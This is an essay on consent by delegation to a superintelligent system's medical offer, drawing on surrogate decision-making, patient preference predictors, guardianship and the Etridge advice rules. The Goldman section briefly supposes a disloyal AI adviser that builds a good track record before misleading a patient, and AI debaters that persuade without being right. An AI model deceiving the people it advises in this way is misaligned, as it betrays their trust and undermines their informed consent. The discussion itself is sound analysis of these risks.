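The argument also assumes that Ana consents to whatever the intermediary accepts. O'Neill gives some reason to doubt this. She describes consent as intransitive, meaning that someone who consents to one thing doesn't automatically consent to what follows from it. A patient who agrees to an operation has not thereby agreed to all its results. In the same way, Ana might agree that the intermediary should decide without agreeing to what it decides.

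The reply is that a client who delegates does more than accept a result. She gives her lawyer the power to settle in her name, so the settlement is hers even if it disappoints her. *Advance research directives*, an article on consent given ahead of time, describes a view on which consent is a declaration, an act that changes what people may do just because someone performs it. On this view, consent can even affect bystanders, who no longer have a duty to stop what the person has allowed. Delegation plausibly works the same way.

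If Ana only defers to advice, she doesn't need this assumption, because she agrees to the treatment herself. But she is then agreeing to something she doesn't understand, so her consent is valid only if Martin is right that knowing whom to trust can substitute for knowing the risks.

### Decisions too personal or too permanent to hand over

People can't delegate every decision. For example, nobody can have a friend consent to sex for them. Perhaps people must also decide for themselves whether to accept a permanent change to their bodies.

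One reason for people to make their own personal decisions is that they usually know their own interests best, an old idea that Sreenivasan connects with John Stuart Mill. This applies to only part of Ana's decision. She is a poor judge of whether the treatment will work, but a very good judge of whether more healthy years are worth a small risk of something as bad as deafness. So the intermediary could settle the factual questions and leave the trade-off to her, which favours deferring to advice over delegating the whole decision. This doesn't work if an effect is unlike anything she has experienced, because the intermediary would then have to judge how much she would mind it, a question about her values that she can't answer herself.

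Another worry is that the treatment is permanent. Selling oneself into slavery is objectionable because it removes nearly all later choices, but an immune treatment leaves Ana free to run the rest of her life, unless it also changes how she thinks or what she wants. She could forbid the intermediary to accept anything that might do so. She can also withdraw the intermediary's authority at any time before the treatment, so if she delegates, it makes sense to build in a delay between the intermediary's consent and the treatment.

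### The blank cheque

The most obvious objection is that Ana would be agreeing to whatever the intermediary accepts. Bromwich points out that if a patient has hardly any idea what she is permitting, it is unclear what her consent has changed between her and the doctor who asked for it. If the doctor knows how little she understands, it is also hard to see how he could believe he has permission. The same problem applies to Ana's proposer, who would know exactly how little she understands.

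On similar grounds, Bromwich rejects Sreenivasan's further suggestion that when reliable reviewers judge a trial to be good for participants, we should treat ignorant consent the same as ignorant refusal. A woman who refuses a procedure without understanding it only misses a benefit, but if she accepts without understanding it, the doctor may violate her rights, however good the procedure is for her.

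The defender of delegated understanding can reply that Ana has filled in most of the cheque. She has authorised a change to her immune system, with no effect on her mind, and perhaps with a limit on the risk of any harm she would find as bad as deafness. If Manson and O'Neill are right that no consent is fully specific, every cheque has some blank space. Surgical patients, for example, rarely specify the stitches. But this reply requires revising the second step of the argument, which was too permissive. Ana does need to understand at least what sort of change she is authorising, so "Do whatever you think is good for me" would not be enough.

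Another weakness of Ana's limits is that she can state them only in her own concepts. If the treatment has an effect that is neither clearly a change to her mind nor clearly something else, the intermediary must work out what she meant to rule out, and she can't follow its reasoning. *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?* describes a condition on trust that makes this problem look serious. A person who trusts another doesn't spell out every term or watch everything he does, but it must be possible to make his relevant actions and motives transparent to her. Taken strictly, this condition rules out Ana's trust, because nobody can make the intermediary's reasoning transparent to her. A looser version might require only that she could learn, in terms she knows, whose interests it served, which kinds of offer it turned down and why. That seems a fair standard for trusting a surgeon, whose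 reasoning most patients can't follow either. But the surgeon's colleagues can follow that reasoning, while no human could follow the intermediary's.

Limits are also useless if the proposer ignores them. *Caring for Valid Sexual Consent* (Israel, 2024) argues that valid consent requires justified trust that the other party can and will stay within its scope. This seems equally true of a treatment whose contents Ana can't inspect. Unless the intermediary could watch the treatment and stop it, she would have to trust the proposer to do only what the intermediary had approved.

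### Trust that is sincere but unfounded

Ana could meet every condition so far and still have picked a bad intermediary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on trust distinguishes justified trust from well-grounded trust, which requires that the trusted party actually be trustworthy. A patient who carefully examines a skilfully forged diploma may be justified in trusting the impostor who owns it, but her trust is not well-grounded.

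According to *Reconsidering Inducing Immunity?*, a person may be trustworthy as a parent but not as a scientist. The trusted party must be competent in the matter at hand and share the truster's interests in it. An assistant that has handled Ana's taxes honestly for ten years has given her little evidence that it understands immunology.

Burgess (2025), in *Reconstituting informed consent to be relational*, says that people decide how much effort to put into a choice based on how important it seems and how trustworthy the people and setting appear, and that much of this happens before conscious thought. He accepts that consent can be valid without full comprehension, but says we can't judge its validity unless someone other than the patient verifies that the professionals and institutions are as trustworthy as they look.

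This answers the objection, but it makes the validity of Ana's consent depend partly on facts she can't see. Two women could have the same evidence and reason in the same way, yet differ in whether their consent was valid. Surgery already works this way, since the impostor's patient hasn't validly consented, however careful she was. The case is harder if the intermediary is honest but mistaken, because nobody has deceived Ana. But if the proposer can see the mistake, as one more capable than the intermediary often would, then by Dougherty's reasoning it can't fairly treat the intermediary's approval as permission.

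### How a novice could choose between experts

Even with help from others, Ana needs some reason to trust one intermediary over another. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig concluded that a layperson's reliance on an expert is blind. Goldman (2001) disagrees in *Experts*. A novice usually lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion, but she may have her own reasons for thinking that the expert's reasons are good, which is what delegated understanding needs.

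Suppose one AI system advises Ana to accept the treatment and another advises her to refuse. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice could use when two experts disagree: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, their credentials, whether they have an interest in the answer, and how often they have been right before.

Their arguments would consist largely of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice can't assess. Ana might still notice that one system answers every objection and the other doesn't, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Two advanced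 AI systems might both be such good debaters that Ana learns nothing from their debate.

Counting experts can mislead as well. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that a thousand of them give a novice little more reason to believe him than he gives alone. Agreement among ten copies of one AI model would add similarly little. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind the guru example isn't true in general, although he accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea. Levy objects that an outsider can't tell how much dependence is too much. Scientists constantly rely on one another for good reasons, and only someone with real knowledge of the field can show that opponents of climate science are wrong to dismiss its consensus as groupthink.

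Credentials help less than usual here. A medical degree is evidence of understanding because the examiners know medicine, but no human examiner knows the science behind Ana's treatment.

Interests and track records look more promising. Ana can find out who built each system, who pays for it and who gains if she says yes. She can also check past predictions. Goldman notes that a novice may be able to verify a statement later even if she can't when the expert makes it. If an expert predicts that a patient will recover by June, anyone can check in June. But the record would cover only results that people can observe, and a disloyal system could be right about thousands of ordinary cases before misleading her about this one.

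Levy thinks that no list of this kind can do what Goldman wants. The criteria help people extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so they work well for those who start with good sources but lead those who trust the wrong people to more of the wrong people. He recommends that philosophers stop trying to solve the novice's problem and work on improving the trust people already have. This means that Ana can't establish the third step of the argument through her own cleverness. She would need a hospital or regulator that deserved her trust to vouch for the intermediary. That works in ordinary medicine because the chain of trust ends with people who understand the treatment, but the people at Ana's hospital and regulator would face the same comprehension gap as she does and would also have to go by interests and track records.

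## Surrogates in medicine: deciding for patients who cannot decide

Hospitals often have to treat people who can't consent, such as patients who are unconscious or have advanced dementia. A surrogate then makes the decisions the patient would otherwise make. Medicine therefore has long experience of one person deciding for another, and researchers have measured how well surrogates do it.

### Who decides, and by what standard

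A capable adult can choose her surrogate in advance by signing a document that gives someone authority over her health care if she loses capacity. If she hasn't done so, most American states give doctors a ranked list of people to turn to. A typical list begins with any court-appointed guardian, followed by the spouse, adult children, parents, siblings, grandchildren and close friends. Her treating doctor usually can't be her surrogate.

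A surrogate is usually expected to apply three standards in order. If the patient stated her wishes while she was capable, for example in an advance directive that refuses a ventilator, the surrogate follows them. If she didn't, the surrogate uses substituted judgment and chooses what she would have chosen, based on what she said and how she lived. If nobody knows enough about her for that, the surrogate uses the best interests standard and chooses what is best for her.

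The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this order in a 1989 book on deciding for others. They derived it from two values, a person's control over her own life and her well-being. A directive comes first because writing it was itself a decision about her own life. Substituted judgment respects her control less directly, because the surrogate has only evidence of what she would have decided. Without such evidence, the surrogate can consider only her well-being. Buchanan and Brock gave a directive less weight than a refusal from a patient who is awake, because the patient wrote the directive before she knew her situation, treatments may have improved since, and nobody was there to argue with her if she was making a mistake.

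Advance directives often aren't available, though. Only 40% of the intensive care patients in *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* had completed one before they came to hospital. The law also varies. In the country that *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) describes, doctors don't have to follow a surrogate's instructions about resuscitation, and they are expected to consider the patient's best interests in every decision. The substituted judgment and best interests standards also overlap. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that the patient's preferences matter under both.

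Substituted judgment and the best interests standard can still conflict. Suppose a woman with a morbid fear of needles has refused every injection for years, and she is now unconscious with an infection that an intravenous drug would cure. She would refuse the drug if she were awake, so substituted judgment, taken literally, requires her husband to refuse it, whereas the best interests standard requires him to accept it.

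Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, discuss a patient like this and would give the drug. They agree with the philosopher Schwan that a surrogate should look for the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, not the one an irrational fear would have led the patient to choose. That seems right for someone who is unconscious and won't feel the needle. But it lets a surrogate dismiss a firm wish by calling it a fear. For example, a son who has left the Jehovah's Witnesses might mistake a parent's refusal of blood for a phobia.

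### How often surrogates get it right

Substituted judgment requires surrogates to predict what a patient would want, and researchers can test those predictions. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies that did this. In each, researchers described hypothetical illnesses to people who still had capacity, asked which treatments they would want, and separately asked their surrogates to predict the answers. In one scenario, the person has had a major stroke, has spent months in a coma on a breathing machine and is unlikely to wake, and the surrogate has to predict whether she would want doctors to try to revive her if her heart stopped.

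The studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

Surrogates were right 68% of the time, whereas a coin toss would get about half of such questions right. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes surrogates as only slightly better than chance when the medically right treatment is unclear. That description is harsh, but surrogates got about one answer in three wrong, and more than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to save or sustain the patient's life.

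The figure could be too high or too low for real hospitals. Surrogates in a study are calm and have time to think, so they might do worse at the bedside. But patients don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the surrogates' errors may reflect this rather than ignorance of the patient's values.

Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them than when they were relatives from the legal list, or when they had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand. Several studies found doctors even less accurate than surrogates.

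Later work gives little reason to revise this. *I Wish I Knew*, a 2025 paper on older couples, describes earlier studies in which discussion mainly made surrogates less likely to say that they don't know, so talking may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. Morrison and colleagues' summary of research on advance care planning, which Earp and colleagues cite in their 2026 paper, found no evidence that planning influences decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals.

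It isn't clear why surrogates make so many mistakes. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, partners believed they should follow each other's wishes but couldn't put their own entirely aside. Some errors may also come from different attitudes to risk. A husband may know that his wife wants to live only if she can recognise her family, yet misjudge how small a chance of that would be enough for her to want treatment.

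There are reasons besides accuracy to rely on relatives. They matter to the patient, who may want them to decide, and some relatives may find comfort in deciding. But patients who want their family to decide may assume that the family knows their wishes. In a study that Earp and colleagues cite in their 2024 paper, only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often surrogates are wrong.

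Deciding for a patient is also hard on the relatives. In 2011 David Wendler and Annette Rid reviewed 40 studies of 2,854 surrogates. Their main finding, as reported in HealthDay's *proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*, was that making these decisions often does emotional harm that lasts for months and sometimes years. Surrogates may doubt that they chose correctly, and they often feel solely responsible.

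### Predicting a patient's wishes from other people's

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a statistical model might do as well. Shalowitz and his co-authors tried the idea with a very simple rule in 2007, and Rid and Wendler worked it out in detail in 2014 under the name of patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their proposal, it would work roughly like this:

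1. Researchers survey a large number of people about their age, education, religion, values and experiences, and ask what treatment they would want in various hypothetical illnesses.
2. A statistical model finds which characteristics go with which preferences.
3. When a patient loses capacity and nobody knows her wishes, a doctor enters her characteristics and her condition.
4. The model estimates how likely she is to want each treatment.

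The 2007 paper gives the example of a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. Nobody knows whether he would want antibiotics. If data showed that 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse them in that condition, his doctors would have strong evidence that he would refuse too. His family could consider the prediction and still make the decision. More radically, the prediction could replace the family's judgment. People could also say in their advance directives which method they prefer.

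No such survey existed, so Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, applied the same rule to every patient. The rule predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and would not want it otherwise. They based it on research into what most Americans find acceptable. In one national survey, 75% of adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery.

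They then tried the rule on scenarios from the earlier studies. It was right in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases.

So surrogates, who had often known the patient for decades, did no better than a rule that used no information about her. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because the researchers left out scenarios it couldn't handle. The remaining scenarios were probably easier, which would explain why surrogates scored ten points higher on them than in the full review. Even so, people who share a life with the patient should have done better than the rule on these questions.

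### A model trained on one person

A rule like this is wrong about everyone whose wishes are unusual. In their 2024 paper, Earp and colleagues propose a personalised version, the P4. They describe a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stopped and who has been in a persistent vegetative state for six months. She left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding. Even if a model of the general population predicted that most young women in her condition would refuse it, a model of S might predict that she would accept.

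Engineers would build one by fine-tuning an ordinary language model, which means training it further, in this case on text that comes from S or describes her. This might include her emails, blog posts and medical records, her answers to questionnaires about treatment, or her choices in games that make players trade one value against another. After she lost capacity, relatives could add what they know about her. The engineers could train more times on the most relevant material, so that a conversation with her doctor outweighs her shopping history.

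Doctors could then ask the model what S would want. It would also estimate how sure she would be and how she would want others to decide for her, for instance how large a part her husband should play. Earp and colleagues want her permission for this if she can still give it. If she can't, they think existing law should apply at first, but otherwise leave the question open. They see the model as an aid to surrogates and hope it would ease the distress of deciding alone.

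### What the tests have found

Earp and colleagues had not finished or formally tested a prototype by April 2026. The closest work is by two of their critics, Starke and Jox, with other researchers. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports their results for 1,811 people in the Swiss part of a survey on ageing. They trained three models to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. The best accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models did better than the participants' own partners.

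The comparison with partners is the important result, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. The model's 70.6% can't be compared directly with the 68% in the 2006 review, because the questions were different. These models were also not language models trained on a person's own writing, so the study doesn't show that such training helps.

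Tests with language models have used artificial patients. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, generated 50 such patients from the choices of real people who had had cancer. Each made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects, cost and the chance of living a long time. GPT-4 was given 28 of each patient's choices and predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. With five examples, its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing.

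Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-4 a harder test in a follow-up presented in May 2026, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, using 605 artificial patients with differing preferences. Each choice was between two donor kidneys, one of which might work longer but take longer to arrive. GPT-4 predicted the patient's choice correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. These figures are encouraging, but a statistical model generated the patients, and real people are likely to be less consistent. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the results may understate what current systems can do.

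In a study outside medicine, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and used the interviews to make a language model answer as each of them would. On a general social survey, the simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest in a 2026 paper that a medical version with "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates. But the study's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it isn't the share of answers predicted correctly. If people repeat their answers 80% of the time, a simulation that does 85% as well is right 68% of the time, which is the accuracy reported for surrogates in 2006.

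No hospital had adopted a patient preference predictor when *Patient preference predictors revisited* appeared in October 2025. The paper attributes this to the models' design, which ignores the setting, timing and relationships in which people make treatment decisions.

### Is a correct prediction the patient's choice?

Some critics think that following a predictor of a patient's preferences would not respect her autonomy even if the predictor were always right. The philosopher Annoni argues that autonomy is more than having one's preferences satisfied. A doctor who decides by tossing a coin doesn't respect the patient's autonomy, even if he happens to do what she wanted.

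Part of this objection concerns the evidence. Treating a woman as most women her age would want to be treated is not the same as following her own values, even if she agrees with those women. The personalised model partly answers this because it relies on what she herself wrote and did.

Other critics think no machine could do the job properly because it can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference. Starke and Jox hold that respecting a patient means understanding her reasoning, which takes the kind of shared history that relatives have with her. In reply, Earp and colleagues imagine a surrogate who knows from a recent conversation what the patient wants, but not why. They argue that doctors would follow the surrogate's report without worrying about autonomy, so it would be a double standard to demand more from a machine.

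This reply is weaker than it looks, because the surrogate in the example passes on a decision that the patient made and stated, while a predictor infers a decision that she may never have made. A fairer comparison is between the predictor and a surrogate who has to guess. Doctors accept surrogates' guesses too, partly because they expect them to be right and partly because the patient may have appointed the surrogate or may want her family to decide.

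The best reply is that a patient can appoint the method in the same way. Mainz, another critic, pointed out that people may have preferences about how others work out their wishes, and may hate the idea of a computer doing it from their social media posts. Earp and colleagues answer that people can decide in advance whether to use a predictor and which data it may use. Someone who has agreed to this has made a real choice about how others will decide for her, though not about what they will decide. A client does the same when she delegates a matter to her lawyer.

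Another objection is practical. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) argues that if a patient's emails and records contain clear evidence of her wishes, people can read it for themselves, and if they don't, the model has nothing reliable to work from. This argument is weaker when the evidence is weak but plentiful, because a model might combine many hints that no relative would have time to collect. But its errors would also be hardest to notice in those cases. Language models tend to sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong, and a tired family may find it difficult to dispute a numerical prediction.

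The critics are right that a prediction isn't a choice. This matters less than it seems for a patient in a coma, because she can't choose and the alternative is to rely on a relative, who is often wrong about what she would want. It matters a great deal if she is awake, because a surgeon who is 99% sure that she will agree to an operation still has to ask her.

### What carries over to Ana

A superintelligent system has offered Ana an immune treatment that no human understands. She is awake and has capacity, so the three standards, which guide others when a patient's own decision isn't available, don't apply to her. If the system predicted that she would later regret refusing, that would not justify treating her refusal like the fear of needles and going ahead. Even the woman with the phobia may refuse an injection while she is awake and capable.

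Ana's difficulty is also nearly the opposite of the one that surrogates solve. A surrogate contributes what they know of the patient's values, and can usually understand the doctor. If a woman has had a stroke, her son knows what a coma is and what it means to die, so a doctor can explain her options to him in a few minutes. He only has to work out which one she would want. Ana knows what she wants from life, but she lacks the concepts in which the proposer would describe the treatment. Her sister lacks them too, so as Ana's surrogate she would understand the treatment no better and would also have to guess at Ana's values.

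A machine that predicted Ana's preferences would solve only half of her problem, mostly the half she can solve herself. A perfect model of her could predict whether she would accept one chance in fifty of something as bad as deafness in return for twenty healthy years, but Ana could answer that question too. If the effect were unlike anything in human experience, the model would do no better than she would, because nothing she has written is about such an effect.

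Earp and colleagues expect a personalised model to learn the underlying structure of a person's preferences and so predict her choices in situations she has never considered. It may well do this for an unfamiliar operation, but nobody could check its prediction about an effect that Ana can't conceive of. Every test so far has compared a prediction with a real or simulated person's answer to a question that people can understand. Ana could answer a question about the effect only if she first acquired the missing concepts, and acquiring them might change what she cared about. Doctors face a milder version of this problem when a patient recovers, because a serious illness can change people so much that their later answers are poor evidence of what they wanted before.

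A preference model could still be useful for questions that Ana could answer but doesn't have time to. A complicated treatment might involve thousands of small trade-offs, such as between tiredness now and strength later, or between two rare side effects. An intermediary that understood the treatment could settle these with a model of her preferences, and some proposals for AI advocates rely on such a model. At the error rates in current tests, it would get hundreds of them wrong. But unlike a patient in a coma, Ana could check a sample of its answers, correct any she wouldn't have given, and refuse to use the model if there were too many.

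## Guardians, supporters and advisers: who has the final say

A surrogate takes over when a patient can't decide at all. Many people who need help can still do part of the deciding themselves, and the law has several arrangements for them. These range from handing every decision to someone else to making sure the person gets independent advice before signing.

### How much of the decision the person keeps

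Guardianship takes the most decision-making power away from a person. *Supported Decision-Making* (Kohn, Blumenthal and Campbell, 2013) describes the usual American procedure. An interested party, such as a parent, tells a court that someone can't make some or all of her own decisions. The judge looks into the facts and may appoint a guardian. A full or "plenary" guardian decides everything, and the ward (the person under guardianship) loses her legal power to decide. A limited guardian decides only certain matters, such as money, and the ward decides the rest.

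Full guardianship is supposed to be a last resort, but judges seem to grant it routinely. According to *Supported Decision making*, a briefing on guardianship reform, the limited evidence suggests that the vast majority of American guardianships are full. Kohn and colleagues cite a 1994 national study in which most hearings lasted less than 15 minutes. They also report that some courts appear to treat a person's disability itself as sufficient grounds for guardianship.

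Supported decision-making leaves the decision with the person. Kohn's *Legislating Supported Decision-Making* (2021) describes it as helping people make decisions they might not manage alone. For example, a man with an intellectual disability wants to rent a flat. His brother reads the lease with him, explains it in plain words and comes along to meet the landlord, but the man chooses the flat and signs the lease. According to *The School-to-Guardian Pipeline* (2026), nearly 40 American states now recognise such arrangements in legislation. Supported decision-making can also keep people out of guardianship, because some courts refuse to appoint a guardian for someone who manages well with help.

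An independent adviser also leaves the whole decision to the person, but the other party can't safely rely on her signature until the adviser has talked to her.

### The dispute over Article 12

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others". The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interpreted the article in *General comment No. 1 (2014)* and concluded that governments must abolish guardianship.

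The committee separates legal capacity, the power to hold rights and act on them, from mental capacity, a person's decision-making skills. It objects to governments taking away legal capacity because of a diagnosis, because officials dislike a person's choice, or because the person fails a test of whether they can understand and weigh information. It says assessors apply this test to disabled people in a discriminatory way and presume they can accurately judge the inner workings of someone else's mind.

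The committee wants support to replace guardianship and says that offering both is not enough. Supporters must follow the person's "will and preferences" rather than her best interests as others see them, and she keeps the right to take risks and make mistakes. If a serious effort fails to establish what she wants, supporters should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. Nobody may consent to medical treatment on her behalf.

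Some people can't make a decision however much support they get. A woman in a coma can't discuss an operation, and someone with very advanced dementia may forget the question before she can answer it. Someone else has to choose for them, even if that person is called a supporter. Choosing according to the best interpretation of the patient's wishes looks much like the substituted judgment that surrogates already use.

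The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities originally defined substitute decision-making by three features joined by "and": the person loses legal capacity, someone else can appoint the decision-maker, and decisions follow the person's objective best interests. A court-appointed decision-maker who followed the patient's own wishes arguably fell outside that definition. The committee later issued a correction changing "and" to "or", so any one of the features now seems to be enough to meet the definition.

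Many governments have not complied. The International Disability Alliance (2025) has collected the committee's findings on individual countries. In 2025 the committee was still concerned about the large number of disabled people under guardianship in Finland, even though Finland had already reformed its law.

The committee has good reason to distrust how courts take decisions away from people, as those 15-minute hearings show. But its ban on surrogates is too broad. A better rule would require support first and allow a surrogate only for decisions the person can't make even with help. Someone with a brain injury might then need a surrogate for the first few weeks and only a supporter as she recovers.

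### What evaluations have found

In 2013 Kohn and colleagues found that, although supported decision-making had been used for years, there was almost no evidence about how people make decisions this way, how it affects them or how good the decisions are. They also worried that it could make people more vulnerable to manipulation. A supporter who describes every option can largely control what the person chooses, and there may be no judge checking on the supporter.

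Later work has not filled the gap. Constanzo, Glen and Krieger, whose organisations ran large pilot projects, also report that there is little empirical evidence of how supported decision-making works "on the ground". The briefing on guardianship reform does mention positive outcomes from pilot studies, but *Help Me to Decide*, a qualitative study of people with intellectual disabilities, calls the outcomes in community settings "insufficiently explored". Hyseni, Martinis and colleagues (2026) describe *I Want to Be Interdependent*, their study of people with serious mental illness, as exploratory.

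Mental health care has more research. Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024), in *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, reviewed 140 articles on programmes that help patients take part in planning their treatment. Some of these programmes involve shared decision-making, in which patient and clinician decide together, so the review isn't only about supported decision-making. Psychiatric symptoms improved significantly in eight of 13 studies, but two of the eight had no control group. For depression, all six controlled studies found no significant difference from usual care. One study found better quality of life than in the control group, and six found no difference.

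These results are mildly encouraging about patients' health but give little evidence about who made the decisions. Only two of the studies measured whether patients gained independence or control, the main promise of supported decision-making. One found an improvement over a control group. The other also found an improvement, but its researchers didn't test whether it was statistically significant.

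Better measurement would be difficult, because an outsider sees the same signature on a lease whether a man decided with his brother's help or his brother decided for him. The supporters in these programmes could also generally understand the options, so the studies can't show whether support would work when the supporters don't understand them either.

### When advice has to come before consent

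English law has developed detailed rules for independent advice in cases about married couples and banks. Typically, a man wants a business loan, the bank wants the family home as security, and his wife agrees to guarantee the debt. If the business fails, she may lose her home. In *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001), known as *Etridge (No 2)*, the House of Lords decided eight such cases together. In seven, the wife said she had signed under her husband's undue influence, meaning that he had misused his power over her or her trust in him. In the eighth, a wife was suing the solicitor who had advised her.

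The judges held that whenever a wife offers to guarantee her husband's debts, the bank must take reasonable steps to make sure she understands the practical consequences. If it doesn't, and her husband pressured or misled her, the bank may lose its claim on the house. A wife who signed freely is bound even if no one advised her, so advice is not strictly a condition of her consent. But the bank rarely knows what happened between the couple, so it protects itself by asking a solicitor to confirm in writing that he has advised her.

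Lord Nicholls, with the support of all the judges, listed what the solicitor should normally do. He should see the wife without her husband present and explain that the bank will rely on this meeting if she later objects. He should tell her in plain language what the documents mean and that she could lose her home or go bankrupt. He should also tell her how much her husband already owes and that the bank might increase the loan without asking her. He should make clear that the decision is hers alone, then ask whether she wants to go ahead or would like him to negotiate, perhaps for a limit on what she can owe.

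The bank must also write to the wife directly, ask her to choose a solicitor, and give the solicitor the financial facts he needs. If it suspects that her husband has misled her, it must tell the solicitor. It can't rely on the solicitor's confirmation if it knows, or should have realised, that she didn't get proper advice.

The solicitor normally has no veto. The lower court had wanted him to satisfy himself that the wife was free from improper influence, starting with whether she could sensibly be advised to make the deal, and to refuse to act if he wasn't satisfied. Lord Nicholls thought this went much too far. He quoted an earlier judge who did not think that "independent and competent advice means independent and competent approval". A wife may make an unwise deal for her own reasons, and the solicitor should withdraw only if it is glaringly obvious that someone is grievously wronging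 her.

Lord Nicholls acknowledged that advice has limits, because a person can fully understand a deal and still sign it under someone else's influence. He called the quality of the solicitors' advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases. Yet he allowed the same solicitor to advise both husband and wife, largely to save money, though he accepted that the solicitor might unconsciously put the wife's interests second. The saving doesn't seem worth that risk when her home is at stake.

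The American rule for living organ donors is stricter about independence. *Condition of participation*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires a hospital's transplant programme to provide each donor with an independent advocate or team of advocates. The advocate must not routinely take part in transplant work. She must know about organ donation, medical ethics and informed consent, and be able to discuss possible family pressure on the donor. Her job is to represent and advise the donor, promote his interests, respect his decision, and ensure that it is informed and free from coercion.

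This last duty goes further than *Etridge*, where Lord Nicholls thought that investigating every wife's freedom from pressure would be intrusive, expensive and inconclusive. The stricter rule makes sense for an operation that permanently removes an organ and doesn't treat the donor. The regulation doesn't say that the advocate may block a donation because she thinks it unwise. But if she has to ensure that the decision is free, she seems to have something like a veto when she believes the donor agreed under pressure, such as a brother's threats.

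Ana's choice is closer to giving up a kidney than to signing a mortgage, because the change is permanent and affects her body. But people who advise kidney donors or mortgage signers are supposed to understand the subject. The Law Society's *Undue influence* says that English solicitors must be satisfied that they have the expertise to interpret or advise on the financial details. No human adviser could claim that expertise in Ana's treatment, so she would need a machine adviser.

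The bank's duties apply to Ana's case more easily. Her proposer would have to answer the intermediary's questions and could not rely on advice it knew was bad. A bank can often say it did not know the advice was bad, because it has no part in the solicitor's meeting with the wife. A superintelligent proposer would probably notice most mistakes, so it could seldom use that excuse.

### Would every adult become a ward?

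If Ana can't understand the treatment, someone might conclude that she needs a guardian. Under Ontario's Health Care Consent Act, for example, a person is capable of deciding about a treatment if she can understand the relevant information and appreciate the reasonably foreseeable consequences of her choice. No adult, including Ana, can do that for effects that no human has a concept for. As superintelligent systems made more of the important offers in people's lives, everyone might gradually come under guardianship.

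One answer is for doctors and courts to judge capacity one decision at a time. A person may be able to choose where she lives but unable to manage her investments. If Ana failed the test for the immune treatment, she would lose only that decision. This limits the damage, but many limited guardianships can add up to something close to a full one.

The test of capacity is also a fixed threshold, which doesn't depend on whether someone else would decide better. In *Starson v. Swayze* (2003), Canada's Supreme Court held that a man with mental illness had the capacity to refuse antipsychotic drugs, even if refusing them was not in his best interests. If better judgment were enough to justify taking over, his psychiatrists could have overruled him, and a good accountant could take control of most people's savings. So the existence of a more able mind doesn't affect Ana's capacity to choose a house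 or a hip replacement.

But a fixed threshold doesn't obviously help her with the immune treatment, since she may fall below it whether or not a better mind exists. However, the decision passes to someone else when a patient lacks capacity, whereas if she has capacity but doesn't understand enough, the doctor doesn't have her consent. When Miguel, the cancer patient, failed to take in the risks of his vaccine trial, the question was whether his consent was valid, and nobody would have suggested a guardian. Ana has the abilities that make up capacity, and she doesn't lose them because one offer contains something no human can understand.

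A human guardian would be no use to Ana, because he couldn't understand the treatment either. A machine might, and someone could propose making it her guardian on the ground that it passes Ontario's test and she doesn't. The UN committee's position is much more attractive here than it was for the woman in a coma. Ana is awake and has clear wishes, so if she can't understand something, the remedy is to help her and leave the decision with her. The only important thing a guardian could do that an adviser couldn't is accept the treatment without her agreement.

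### To explain, to recommend, to veto, to consent

Ana can keep the final say and still give her intermediary some power over the decision. She could let it explain the treatment, recommend an answer, veto the treatment, or consent for her.

An intermediary that only explains does the same job as the solicitor in *Etridge*. It tells the person the consequences in her own terms and makes sure she knows she can refuse. This is enough when the facts can be put in words she knows. Otherwise, it can tell her only that something is missing and how serious that is, without helping her decide what to do.

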